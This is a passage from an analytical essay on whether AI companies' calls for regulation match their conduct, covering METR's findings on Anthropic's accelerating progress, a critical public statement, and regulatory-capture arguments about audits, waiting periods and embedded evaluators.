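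Meta set up its own committees to oppose state regulation of AI. This is consistent with how little regulation it has asked for, but it also means Meta can't claim that asking discharged its share of the blame. Demis Hassabis welcomed Amodei's September essay on Google's behalf, but Google then remained on the other side of the Massachusetts debate. The best evidence in xAI's favour is Musk's support for SB 1047, and his one-line reply to Amodei two years later adds little.

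### Speeding up while urging a slowdown

Anthropic's lobbying matches its public statements better than OpenAI's does, but its conduct is harder to defend. METR found in November 2026 that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that it appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before October 2025. Chan and Huamani caution that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the change look bigger.

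METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. Its researchers believed that AI itself was doing much of the work of improving AI. A company in this position will speed up unless it decides not to. If AI doubles what each researcher gets done, Anthropic would have to move roughly half of that effort to other work, such as safety, to return to last year's pace. In November it moved dozens of technical staff and delayed one training run, but these steps are probably much too small to offset a doubling.

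Another METR finding may be more damaging. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic has campaigned for transparency laws, arguing that the public needs to see the risks as they emerge. By that standard, an understated report is a more direct failure than rapid progress. But Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish this conclusion, which no transparency law required. The company didn't immediately comment on the findings.

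On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

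This is essentially Hourdequin's complaint about integrity. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The charge also applies to OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 while its chief scientist warns about the pace. Anthropic has invited closer scrutiny by presenting itself as the careful company, but a developer that gave no warnings would be no safer.

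Anthropic defended the February change at the time by arguing that pausing alone would backfire. Amodei answered the wider charge in his essay of 30 November, arguing that the company's influence had lowered the risk overall. The delay and waiting period he announced that day are better replies than that argument, because outsiders can check them. They bring Anthropic closer to passing the fourth test, though its waiting period is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose.

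### Whom would the rules serve?

Critics also suspect that developers ask for regulation because it would help them. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out new competitors.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Karpf says Amodei wants the government to require the testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, suggests further motives. A voluntary slowdown could prevent a stricter law, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Expensive standards and limits on chip exports could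 hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. Overstretched companies could also use a pause to recover their costs, or to explain away a plateau in performance.

Some of these suspicions are easier to check than others.

| What to look at | Would support the suspicion | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the costs | Fixed costs that small companies struggle to pay | Exemptions for small companies |
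| What changes for the caller | It already does everything the law requires | It would have to slow down or spend much more |
| Effect on its lead | Rivals find it harder to catch up | Rivals find it easier |
| Who checks compliance | Evaluators who depend on the company | Officials with legal powers and their own budget |
| Reaction to a stricter bill | The company resists it | The company supports it |

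The Massachusetts plan does fairly well on the first row. If an audit cost $5 million, three a year would cost 3% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.03% for one earning $50 billion. That would favour the largest companies, but those below $500 million would pay nothing, so the plan would do little to keep start-ups out of the market. Anthropic's support for it is still weak evidence of sacrifice, because the company already gives METR access.

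The waiting period in Amodei's November proposal is stronger evidence against capture. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, the leader would have to wait while the companies behind it caught up. Anthropic is usually at or near the front, so it would be asking for a rule that hurt it more than most companies. A cap that froze every company at its present speed would be more suspicious, since it would preserve the current ranking.

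METR's findings also undermine the theory that Anthropic wants a slower pace as an excuse for a plateau in its own progress. Its researchers found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating, and they found no shortage of computing power or data holding it back.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators, which concerns who would pay them, is harder to dismiss. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If the company's backers match the engineers' salaries, he thinks the evaluators won't be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. A legislator could reduce the problem by funding evaluators from a levy on all developers, letting a public body assign them, and barring them from joining a company they had recently inspected. Whether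 Anthropic and OpenAI support these conditions would be better evidence of their motives than another essay.

Even a self-interested request for regulation can lead to a good law. In 1986 DuPont, then the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. The next year's Montreal Protocol worked anyway, because governments negotiated the limits and made them binding on DuPont and its competitors.
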